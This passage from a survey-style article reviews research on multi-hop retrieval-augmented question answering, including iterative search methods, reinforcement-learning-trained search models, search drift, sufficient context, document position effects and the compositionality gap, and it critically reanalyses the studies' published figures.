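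Khot and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search on 500 questions from each of four datasets, using BM25 for both. With OpenAI's GPT-3, recall of the gold paragraphs rose by 11 points on HotpotQA, 23 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 13 on MuSiQue and 21 on IIRC. Answer F1 rose by 7, 13 and 7 points on the first three datasets and did not improve on IIRC. GPT-3 answered IIRC questions about equally well without documents, so it had probably learned many of the answers in training. A model with 3 billion parameters using IRCoT outperformed GPT-3 using a single search, although GPT-3 is 58 times larger.

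Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Reasoning in Trees*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, IRCoT's average F1 was 53.6, Self-Ask's 50.2 and a single search's 45.8. But with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, IRCoT (41.7) and Self-Ask (44.4) both did worse than a single search (48.0). On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, Wei and colleagues found that IRCoT did worse than a single search even with GPT-4o-mini, scoring 26.1% against 29.0%. The collections and settings differ, but searching in several steps evidently helps only if the model writes good intermediate steps.

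IRCoT is especially vulnerable to mistakes in its intermediate steps. If the model writes that the architect was Edda Moss, that sentence becomes the next query, and the search returns passages about Edda Moss. Shi and colleagues' own system, RT-RAG, tries to prevent this by planning before it searches. It has the model split the question into a tree of sub-questions five times and keeps the most common tree structure. It then answers the sub-questions from the bottom of the tree up, sampling five answers to each and keeping the most frequent one. If the evidence is insufficient, the model must answer "None", and the system rewrites the query. With GPT-4o-mini, RT-RAG's average F1 was 64.9. It needs many more calls to the model, and voting cannot help if all five samples make the same mistake.

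### Models trained to search

Prompted models were never trained to use a search engine. Demonstrations can teach them, but good demonstrations are hard to produce in large numbers, according to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). In 2025 researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which lets a model try many approaches and rewards those that lead to a correct answer.

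In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes out its reasoning and places any search query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the system pauses the model, runs the query, inserts the results into the text and lets the model continue. The model can then search again or give its answer, up to a fixed number of actions. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no direct reward for a good query.

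Ordinary training by gradients cannot pass through this process, because a search engine's output does not change smoothly with the words of the query. Reinforcement learning needs only the reward. In one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each attempt with the average. If two of five attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.4. The successful attempts are 0.6 above it, so training makes their words more likely, and the others are 0.4 below it, so training makes theirs less likely. Leaving out some scaling and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, training maximises for each attempt the average of

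min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

over the tokens the model wrote. A is the attempt's advantage over the average, and r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Clip(r) keeps r between, for example, 0.8 and 1.2. With A = 0.6, raising a token's probability by half gives the smaller of 0.90 and 0.72, so nothing is gained beyond the first 20%. This keeps each update small.

The text includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. Jin and colleagues leave the tokens in those passages out of the training calculation, because including them would also adjust how likely the model is to write the passages itself.

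Averaged over seven question sets, Search-R1 outperformed methods that retrieve without this training by 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 20% with a 3-billion-parameter model. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 42% correct would count as 40%. *ReSearch* (2025) presents a model trained in much the same way, also without labelled reasoning steps.

A reward based only on the final answer has the same flaw as RAG's training signal. A model that reads only passage C and guesses "Torvik" gets the same reward as one that follows the chain, and every word in its attempt gets the same credit. A model that follows the chain but answers "the town of Torvik" gets no reward.

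An independent test suggests that the reward for exact matches shaped what the models learned. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,305 new questions about Wikipedia, all in the same framework, which alternates reasoning and search. On two-hop comparison questions, Search-R1 gave exactly the right answer 64.5% of the time, against 52.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from. But when a language model judged whether the answers were right in substance, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.5% and Search-R1 65.4%. Much of the gain in exact match on these questions therefore came from learning the expected answer format. The shared framework also differs from the format in which Search-R1 was trained, which may have lowered its scores.

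The table shows results on the chain questions. The last column uses the language model as judge, and the others use exact match.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 4 hops, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | 47.8 | 41.4 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Grok-4 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 20.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.7 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.9 | 13.5 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
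| ReSearch (7B) | 28.2 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 25.5 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the small models to GPT-4o's level, but they still scored far below GPT-5. The scores on four-hop questions are all multiples of 1/84, so there are probably only 84 of them, and GPT-5's lead over o4-mini in exact match is a single question.

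### How errors build up

If a system succeeds on each hop 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes four hops only 41% of the time. The calculation behind MuSiQue's filter uses the same reasoning. GPT-5's scores on chains follow this pattern closely. It scored 48.4% on two hops, which implies a success rate of 69.6% per hop and predicts 33.7% on three hops and 23.4% on four. It actually scored 33.3% and 22.6%.

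The match is partly luck. The same calculation is too low for Grok-4, predicting 26.9% and 17.4% when the model scored 34.2% and 20.2%, and too high for Qwen2.5-72B, predicting 23.1% and 14.2% when it scored 18.0% and 8.3%. Real hops are not independent, and some of the dependencies between them raise the score while others lower it.

Some questions are harder than others at every hop, for instance because they concern obscure people. If a system succeeds on 95% of hops in half the questions and 65% in the other half, the average is still 80%, but it completes all four hops in about 50% of questions because its successes cluster in the easy half. A system can also correct its mistakes. If it notices half of its failed hops and a second attempt works 80% of the time, its success rate per hop rises from 80% to 88%, and it completes all four hops 60% of the time. Shortcuts and remembered answers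 also help.

However, a wrong name at an early hop makes the later queries useless. Later hops can also be harder even when the earlier ones succeed, because the model has more irrelevant text to read by then. Multiplying the success rates of the hops still gives the overall chance of success if each rate is conditional on the earlier hops having succeeded, but in practice that rate does not stay at 80%.

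You and colleagues built each long question by extending a shorter one, so they could see how far a model got. When GPT-5 failed on a four-hop chain, the longest shorter version it answered correctly had 2.4 hops on average, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o. Correct answers took about as many steps as the question had hops. On four-hop chains, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it answered correctly and 8.3 when it did not, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 and 2.8. So when they failed, GPT-5 tended to take too many steps and DeepSeek-R1 too few.

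They trace most failures to how the model first splits up the question. In one case, the model put a detail about a player's sixth game-winning play into the wrong step, then invented a sub-question about the first professional team he had faced, which was not part of the original question. Models mostly kept to a faulty plan even after the search results contradicted it. GPT-4o scored low for a simpler reason: models can choose how many passages each search returns, and it requested far fewer than GPT-5 or Grok-4.

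### Search drift

When a system answers a question wrongly and its searches never returned a passage it needed, the retriever may not be at fault. Wei and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. Either no query would have made the retriever return the passage, or some query would have, but the system never sent it. They call the second case search drift.

In one example, the question is who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the expected answer is his second wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. The collection contained passages with the right facts, but A-RAG, a system in which a language model chooses its own searches, found a passage about William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and then searched for Nell's wife.

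If a system misses a passage but a changed version finds it with the same retriever and collection, then a query that returns the passage exists, and the original system could have sent it. If the changed version also misses the passage, some untried query might still have worked. Nobody can try every possible query, so it is impossible to show directly that no query would have returned the passage.

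Wei and colleagues therefore changed only how the search chooses its next query. Their system, ExecutionRAG, first searches with the original question and then has the language model write a list of sub-questions based on the results. Each entry has a status (waiting, being searched, answered or dropped), a short note and the passages that support it. For the library question, the list might have entries for the architect's name and birthplace. The system picks an open entry, builds a query from the question, the entry and its note, and updates the list with what it finds. Ordinary program code outside the model keeps supporting passages on record and prevents open entries from disappearing unless the model explicitly drops them. The system answers when no entry is open or after 15 rounds.

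One experiment compared ExecutionRAG with A-RAG on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using the same search tools and language model, GPT-4o-mini, for both. It tested each system with two embedding models, the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The table sorts the wrong answers by cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | MiniLM, A-RAG | MiniLM, with the list | Qwen3, A-RAG | Qwen3, with the list |
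|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search never returned a needed passage | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| System gave no answer | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Judge rejected an answer containing the right words | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Wrong answers given without a needed passage fell from 382 to 234 with the first embedding model and from 383 to 274 with the second. Accuracy rose much less, from 44.9% to 50.2% and from 42.3% to 42.8%. With the list, the system more often answered before it had enough evidence or gave no answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that once the search stays on course, the main difficulty is checking whether the evidence is sufficient.

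The fall from 382 to 234 overstates the improvement, because the two systems' errors are classified differently. If ExecutionRAG marked a sub-question as answered without having found the needed passage, the error counts as a reasoning error. A-RAG has no list of sub-questions, so the same mistake counts as a missing passage. In the extreme case where all 138 of ExecutionRAG's reasoning errors are of this kind, the comparable figure would be 372 instead of 234. With the second embedding model it would be 395, more than A-RAG's 383. Answers in which the system gave up also have their own row, whether or not a passage was missing. The true reduction lies between these extremes and the published counts. The totals have a smaller discrepancy, since an accuracy of 50.2% implies 498 wrong answers and the table has 533.

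The results on 2WikiMultiHopQA are better evidence that the list helps. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with the first embedding model and from 55.2% to 68.3% with the second, while the system read about as much retrieved text as A-RAG did. On HotpotQA, where many questions need only one paragraph, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points with the first model. The list works best when a question has several dependent sub-questions to track, although on MuSiQue it made the system read 43% more text and nearly doubled the cost per question, to about 0.6 cents.

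Neither the first search nor the updates to the list of sub-questions are essential. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 48.7% when the model wrote the list without searching first and 48.3% when it never updated the list, compared with 44.9% for A-RAG. Writing down the sub-questions at the start accounts for much of the gain.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and stronger models may keep track of open sub-questions without a written list. The share of failures due to drift therefore depends on the model, though the argument about what a recovered passage proves applies regardless of the model used.

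### Step-by-step search against all the gold passages at once

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that all 11 language models they tested did better when they searched in several steps than when they received every gold passage in the prompt. The models answered 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops in three conditions: without documents, with all the gold passages, and with a search of up to five rounds. In each round the search returned ten passages, and the model wrote a partial answer before its next query. Average accuracy was 37% without documents, 69% with the gold passages and 81% with step-by-step search.

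Astaraki and colleagues suggest that a model does better with a few passages at a time, and that its partial answers help it find the right next fact. But the amount the models wrote also differed between conditions. GPT-4o wrote about 10 tokens per question with the gold passages, little more than the answer, and about 450 with search, where its accuracy rose from 56% to 82%. Chain-of-thought prompting helps on such questions without extra search, so an unknown part of that gain comes from the writing. No condition gave the models the gold passages and also asked for partial answers, which would have separated the two effects.

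Models that reason at length before answering provide a fairer comparison. They gained 9.7 points on average from searching, against 15.4 for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 74% to 88%, but it wrote about 3,500 tokens when searching, against 550 otherwise, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of searching. The average gains are also net of losses. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions only with the search, but it failed on about 11% that it had answered with the gold passages, for a net gain of 2.7 points.

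Search still failed in two familiar ways. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, accuracy was 78% when the search had found something on every hop and 49% when it had missed on at least one. In other cases, the search drifted to a similar but wrong chemical, such as a benzylic compound where the chain led to a phenoxyl one, which is the same error as searching for Nell's wife. This happened in 11% of GPT-5's runs and 24% of Mistral Large's. Accuracy was 31% in runs with drift and 85% in the others. Hard questions probably cause both the drift and some of the wrong answers, so the 54-point difference is not all due to drift.

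Models also omitted the linking name from later searches. In 47% of the cases where GPT-4o made a second search, its query contained none of the key names from its partial answer. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as the model correcting a poor first guess, because the rate fell in later steps. But omitting the name is a mistake if the guess was right, and the measure doesn't show whether it was.

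Some newer models had difficulty stopping at the right time. When a model stopped with too few searches and too little evidence, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 74% when it stopped at the right time. Searching for longer than necessary barely reduced accuracy. GPT-5 often stopped after one search, and its answers at that point were right about 64% of the time, compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On multi-hop questions it could already answer from memory, GPT-5 skipped the instructed checking in 32% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never skipped it.

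For 87% of the questions the model got wrong, the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, but the model chose something else or gave a vague reply.

### Searching broadly before following a chain

Several of these failures begin when the system commits early to one passage. *PAR²-RAG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) delays that commitment by first writing about five different queries for the question, running them all and pooling the results. It then follows the chain step by step, and after each step a separate model checks whether the evidence is sufficient or another search is needed.

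For the library question, the pool might contain passages about the library, its architect and architects' birthplaces in general. It would probably not contain passage B, because none of the opening queries can include Ada Quill's name. Broad search makes passage A more likely to be in the pool with passage C, but the later steps still have to find passage B.

Li and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with a language model as judge. They also ran each half of the system alone. The table shows the percentage of MuSiQue questions answered correctly.

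| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 49.8 | 54.2 | 62.2 |
| Broad search only | 53.9 | 60.3 | 66.1 |
| Step-by-step search only | 51.6 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Both | 61.5 | 62.2 | 68.3 |

The full system beat IRCoT on MuSiQue by almost 12 points with GPT-4.1 and by 6 points with GPT-5.2 in its medium reasoning mode. On this benchmark, though not on all of them, the choice of method mattered less for the stronger model. Averaged over all four benchmarks, IRCoT scored 70.0% with GPT-4.1 and 67.5% with GPT-5.2 in medium mode, so a better model does not always improve the results of a procedure designed for an older one.

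Extra searches add distractors as well as evidence, and more steps did not always improve accuracy. In a smaller test on 300 MuSiQue questions, the full system's accuracy rose from 61% with three steps to 68% with seven, then fell to 63% with ten.

### How far these findings apply to current models

The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025. The leading companies have since released several stronger generations, so some of the weaknesses behind the percentages above are probably less common now. On four-hop chains, GPT-5 answered nearly five times as many questions exactly right as GPT-4o, and it got much further into the questions it failed.

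The reasons for searching in steps are more durable. Even a very capable model cannot put Ada Quill's name in a query until it has learned the name from passage A or from training. Early errors still carry over into later steps, although a stronger model should make fewer of them and notice more. The drift study and the chemistry study both found models stopping before they had enough evidence. GPT-5 did this more than several older models, so better general ability did not remove the problem by itself.

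Scores on established benchmarks are becoming a poor measure of whether newer models search better. In Li and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 79% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 43% of the MuSiQue questions with no documents at all. With search, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 61.5% of the MuSiQue questions, although the full system had found all the needed documents for only 46%. GPT-4.1 therefore answered at least 15% of the questions correctly from incomplete evidence, by drawing on memory, a shortcut or a guess.

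## Why models miss or fail to join facts they have been given

A system can retrieve passages that contain the correct answer and still give a wrong one, as often happened in the chemistry study by Astaraki and colleagues.

Suppose the search for the library question has returned passage A, which names Ada Quill as the architect, and some text about her. Three different failures are still possible:

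- The text about Ada Quill describes her buildings but does not give her birthplace.
- The text gives her birthplace, but the model overlooks it among the other passages and answers "Melby", from passage C.
- The model picks up both facts but does not put them together.

The wrong answer looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If the retrieved text lacks the fact, the system has to search again. If the model overlooks the fact, a shorter or better-ordered prompt may help. If it fails to join the facts, it has to reason better or write out its steps.

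### Passages that do not state the fact

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, argue that almost half of the failed hops on MuSiQue fail because the right passage does not state the needed fact. They ran a Self-Ask system on the 2,417 questions (6,404 hops) of MuSiQue's development set. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the sub-questions, and BM25 returned three passages for each. For each hop, they then gave GPT-4.1-mini MuSiQue's own sub-question and the passages retrieved up to that hop, without the expected answer, and asked whether the passages were enough to answer the sub-question.

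It found the passages sufficient for 49.1% of the hops. The share fell from 68.5% at the first hop to 18.5% at the fourth, because later searches depend on names that earlier searches have to find.

Mo and colleagues then checked which hops had their gold passage, leaving out three hops without a marked passage. Of the other 6,401, 30.7% lacked the gold passage, 27.3% had it but, according to the judge, lacked the fact, and 42.0% had both. They call the 27.3% extraction failures and conclude that even a perfect retriever would not fix them.

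That figure is probably about three times too high. In an appendix, Mo and colleagues count a hop as having its gold passage only if the search had returned the passage at that hop, and the split changes a great deal:

| | Main count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 (30.7%) | 3,129 (48.9%) |
| Gold passage present, fact judged absent | 1,749 (27.3%) | 598 (9.3%) |
| Gold passage present, fact judged present | 2,690 (42.0%) | 2,677 (41.8%) |

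The main count includes 1,164 more hops with a gold passage than the stricter count, and the judge found the fact in only 13 of them, about 1%. When the search returned the gold passage at the hop itself, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. Passage quality is unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, the main count includes gold passages that the search returned only at a later hop, so the judge never saw them. In those cases, the judge's failure to find the fact is not evidence that the passage lacked it.

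The true count may be lower than 598. Mo and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 200 hops, and the two agreed on 92%. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge missed an answer that the human had found. Trivedi and colleagues also built MuSiQue from questions that each came with a passage answering them, so passages without the answer are unlikely. Some sub-questions exist only in shorthand, such as "Green ≫ performer". GPT-4.1-mini rewrote these as sentences, and a poor rewrite could make a passage seem to lack an answer it contains.

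A rough calculation also supports this. MuSiQue questions have 2.65 hops on average. If 27.3% of hops had no stated fact, and these hops were spread at random, only about 43% of questions (0.727 to the power of 2.65) would have all their facts. Yet the same system answered 60.9% correctly once Mo and colleagues improved its search. The calculation is not proof, because GPT-4.1-mini can fill some gaps from memory and the missing facts may cluster in certain questions.

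The improved search retrieved 20 passages for each hop, reranked them with a cross-encoder and kept the best three. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. It rose by 25.3 points where the gold passage had been missing and fell by half a point on the extraction failures. Mo and colleagues take this as evidence of a limit on accuracy that no retriever can overcome. But if the system had already found most of the gold passages for the extraction failures at a later hop, a better search had nothing to add, and the result is little evidence of whether those passages state the fact.

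Some of the effect does seem real. With Contriever, a dense retriever, the stricter count gives 725 extraction failures on MuSiQue, or about 11% of hops. On HotpotQA, the shares are 3.1% with BM25 and 4.5% with Contriever. So a passage on the right subject may lack the needed fact in a few per cent of hops, and perhaps in a tenth on MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark. A system that only checks whether it has found a page about Ada Quill will miss this kind of failure.

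### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, ask the same question about all the passages together. They define a context as sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. Passages A and B together are sufficient for the library question, but neither is sufficient alone. The definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to a live question. For the same reason, a context can be sufficient but wrong, for example if passage B gives the wrong town.

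The definition is strict about inference. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It would be enough if the text added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples, while checking whether the correct answer appears in the text was right on 81%. When given 500 MuSiQue questions, each with its 20 paragraphs, the model rated the context insufficient for 55.4%.

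That result is odd, because the 20 paragraphs include all the gold ones, and human annotators did well with them. Cutting the text to 6,000 tokens doesn't explain it, since allowing 10,000 made almost no difference. Part of the explanation is probably that readers infer a lot without noticing. One question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it isn't stated that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A strict rater calls this context insufficient, while most people would answer the question. The 115 test examples also came from other datasets, so the 93% may not hold for MuSiQue. Both results also depend on a strict model as judge, so Joren and colleagues' result gives only weak support to Mo and colleagues'.

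When the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered correctly. When they failed, they gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. With insufficient context, models were still right in 35% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the text supplied one of the two facts needed and the model already knew the other.

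Giving the models documents also made them decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. A system that retrieves only passage C may therefore be more likely to answer "Melby" than one that retrieves nothing.

To reduce such errors, Joren and colleagues trained a simple formula that predicts when an answer will be wrong from the rating of the context and the model's own confidence. If the system declines to answer then, the share of its remaining answers that are correct rises by 2% to 10%. For speed, they used a smaller rater that reads 1,600 tokens at a time and accepts the context if any one piece is sufficient. If passages A and B fall into different pieces, neither piece is sufficient, and the rater rejects a context that answers the question. The 2020 RAG model has the same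 weakness. For Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller models, the rating did not help on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy there, 18.4%, but the one-piece rule may have contributed.

### Where the documents stand in the prompt

Models still make many errors when the facts seem to be available. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict their judge's verdicts. On the 556 questions where it flagged no hop as missing its fact, the system still got 31.3% wrong. The classifier matches the judge's verdict only 79% of the time, so some facts were probably missing, but the model must also have missed facts it was given or failed to join them.

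*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. A multi-hop question adds a further problem because the two facts needed to answer it can be in different parts of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 documents for each question, two of them gold, and divided the list into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each. They varied only where the gold documents appeared. The table shows the percentage of two-hop MuSiQue questions that three models answered exactly right. The largest model was tested on only the first 600 of the 1,246 questions.

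| Position of the two gold documents | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 29.7 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Both in the middle | 18.7 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| One at the beginning, one in the middle | 21.5 | 30.1 | 30.5 |

The distance between the gold documents mattered much less than their position in the list. Moving them up to five places apart within the same part of the list changed accuracy by 1.9 points on average, while moving both to another part changed it by 8.3 points. Earlier studies had reported that accuracy falls steadily as the distance between the facts grows.

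Zhang and colleagues call the result for split documents the weakest link effect, in which accuracy falls to the level of the worse position. This fits the 32-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse with split documents than with both in the middle. It fits the smaller models less well. Ministral scored 21.5% with split documents, about halfway between its 18.7% for the worse position and its 24.2% average for the two positions.

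If a model noticed each document independently, its score for split documents would be the square root of the product of the other two scores, which is 23.6% for Ministral, 31.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 35.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. All three models scored lower than this, so splitting the facts lowers scores further, though usually by less than the name suggests.

Models may do better with the gold documents at the beginning partly because of the prompt's layout. The MuSiQue prompt puts the question before the documents, so the first documents are also the nearest to it. In NeoQA, the set of questions about fictional news, the question comes last, and position mattered much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest the difference also arises because NeoQA's distractors come from the same fictional story as the gold articles. When they replaced the distractors with articles from other stories, Qwen2.5-7B's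 accuracy was 62.3% with the gold articles at the beginning and 58.5% with them at the end.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models overlooked the documents or could not combine them by adding a hint to the prompt, "The answer is in Document X and Document Y", with the numbers of the two gold documents. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were at the end, and by 1.7 to 7.3 points when they were at the beginning. With the hint, Qwen2.5-7B also gave the gold documents a larger share of its attention, mostly in its later layers. When the gold documents were at the beginning and the hint pointed to other documents, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 38.2% to 19.0%.

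Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the points recovered with the hint are an upper limit on the errors due to overlooking. The hint directs attention to the right documents, but it also makes the reasoning easier by cutting the choice from 18 documents to two. The researchers tested only one list length and no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### More documents at the same length

Adding documents usually lengthens the prompt, so it is unclear which of the two makes a question harder. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, separated the two effects using MuSiQue's sets of 20 documents. They removed some distractors and lengthened the remaining documents with more text from the same Wikipedia articles until the prompt was as long as before. The gold passages stayed at about the same position.

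Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did 5% to 10% better on average with fewer documents, even though the prompt was no shorter. According to the published abstract, adding documents lowered performance by up to 20%. Qwen2 scored about the same however many documents it was given.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reading many documents is difficult for reasons other than the length of the text. But their method changed the kind of text as well as the number of documents. They removed distractors that a search had chosen for their resemblance to the question, and added text that stood next to a passage in its article. Resemblance to the question may matter more than the number of documents. Their control experiment supports this, because when they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models improved as documents were added.

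In the library example, random paragraphs about pea plants or Belarus are easy to ignore, but passage C is harder to ignore because it resembles the question. A better retriever returns more passages like C, so improving the search can make the reading model's task harder.

When the prompts contained only the gold passages, the scores were higher but far from perfect. F1 was 0.61 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 0.44 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Since these prompts contained no distractors, something else caused the remaining errors.

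### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues, who also introduced Self-Ask, tested GPT-3 models without documents on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. They also asked the two parts of each question separately. The models often answered both parts correctly but the whole question wrongly. The compositionality gap is the share of questions for which this happens. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks.

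The model has to answer without writing intermediate steps, so it must find and use the bridge entity in its internal layers. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of this in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. One of their 45,595 prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt does not name.

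They tested the two hops as follows:

1. They took the model's internal values at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly these pointed to the word "Stevie". They then replaced the song with "Thriller", which is by someone else. If the signal for "Stevie" was stronger with "Superstition", the model had probably worked out who the singer was.
2. They changed the internal values slightly to strengthen the signal for "Stevie". If the model's predictions then moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", it was probably using the name to find the mother.

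The first test succeeded about 70% of the time and the second about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Both succeeded for about 40% of the prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, both would succeed about 42% of the time, so finding the bridge entity does not seem to make the model more likely to use it. Larger models did better on the first test but not on the second. Results also varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of the types both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time.

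Later work on models' internal layers supports this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies in which a model correctly recalls the bridge entity, but its later layers often don't use it.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts to rule out remembered answers. The models could not join two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes join an invented fact to one they had already learned.

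Recent models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, reports a test in which models had to answer immediately questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three hops the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four hops every model was close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be too high, because its reasoning cannot be switched off and some of it may have gone unreported.

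The two best scores came with a prompt that included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers add no relevant information, but they give the model more tokens to process before answering. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score was 46%.

### Joining facts that are in the prompt

In RAG, the facts are in the prompt, so the model does not have to recall them. This should make them easier to join, but the model can still fail to do so.

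*Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) describes a simple test. Three short sentences give the birth years of three people, three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a final question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which is right a third of the time. The largest ordinary transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

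A much larger model can join the facts it is given. In the January post, Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year, and had to answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, it correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Repetition may help because, on the second pass, the model processes each fact after having seen all the others. But the tables require only exact matching, whereas the library question also requires the model to recognize that "designed" in passage A corresponds to "architect".

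Some questions require a rule that no passage states. Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022), in *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering*, studied StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They replaced some of the gold paragraphs with distractors to simulate better and worse retrieval. When the share of gold paragraphs rose from 20% to 100%, accuracy rose only from 63% to 66%, a difference within the variation between runs. On yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, the same change raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.8%.

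One StrategyQA question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The gold paragraphs describe the children of each. The model has to count them and then assume that the man with more children has more living descendants, which is neither stated nor certain. People answered about 87% of such questions correctly. The T5-based model in this study is small and old by current standards, so its error rate is out of date. The example still shows why a model may fail even when the search returns the right paragraphs.

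### Attention or reasoning

Zhang and colleagues argue that the compositionality gap is often a failure of attention, because telling a model which documents to use restores much of the lost accuracy. If they are right, developers should focus on helping models attend to the relevant evidence before improving their reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim, that distractors and their arrangement cause some of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when given only the two gold documents and 23.3% on average when given all 18, a drop of about 17 points. But it still got 59.5% wrong with only the gold documents. Press and colleagues also found the compositionality gap in questions asked without any documents, where there was nothing in the prompt to overlook.

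Some of those errors come from the scoring, because Zhang and colleagues count only exact matches on MuSiQue. They estimate that a more lenient measure would add 8 to 15 points, but even with 15 more points, about 45% of the answers would be wrong. It is also unclear how many of these are failures to join facts. Finding out would require asking the model each sub-question separately, with its own document, and counting the cases where it answers both parts but not the whole question. Press and colleagues ran this test without documents.

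Extended reasoning, in which a model writes at length before answering, can help with both problems, because the model can write down Ada Quill's name and then look through the documents again. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B only the gold documents, extended reasoning raised its MuSiQue score from 42.5% to 44.7%. They report that with extended reasoning the model did at least as well with 18 documents as with the gold ones alone, while the other models' scores fell a lot.

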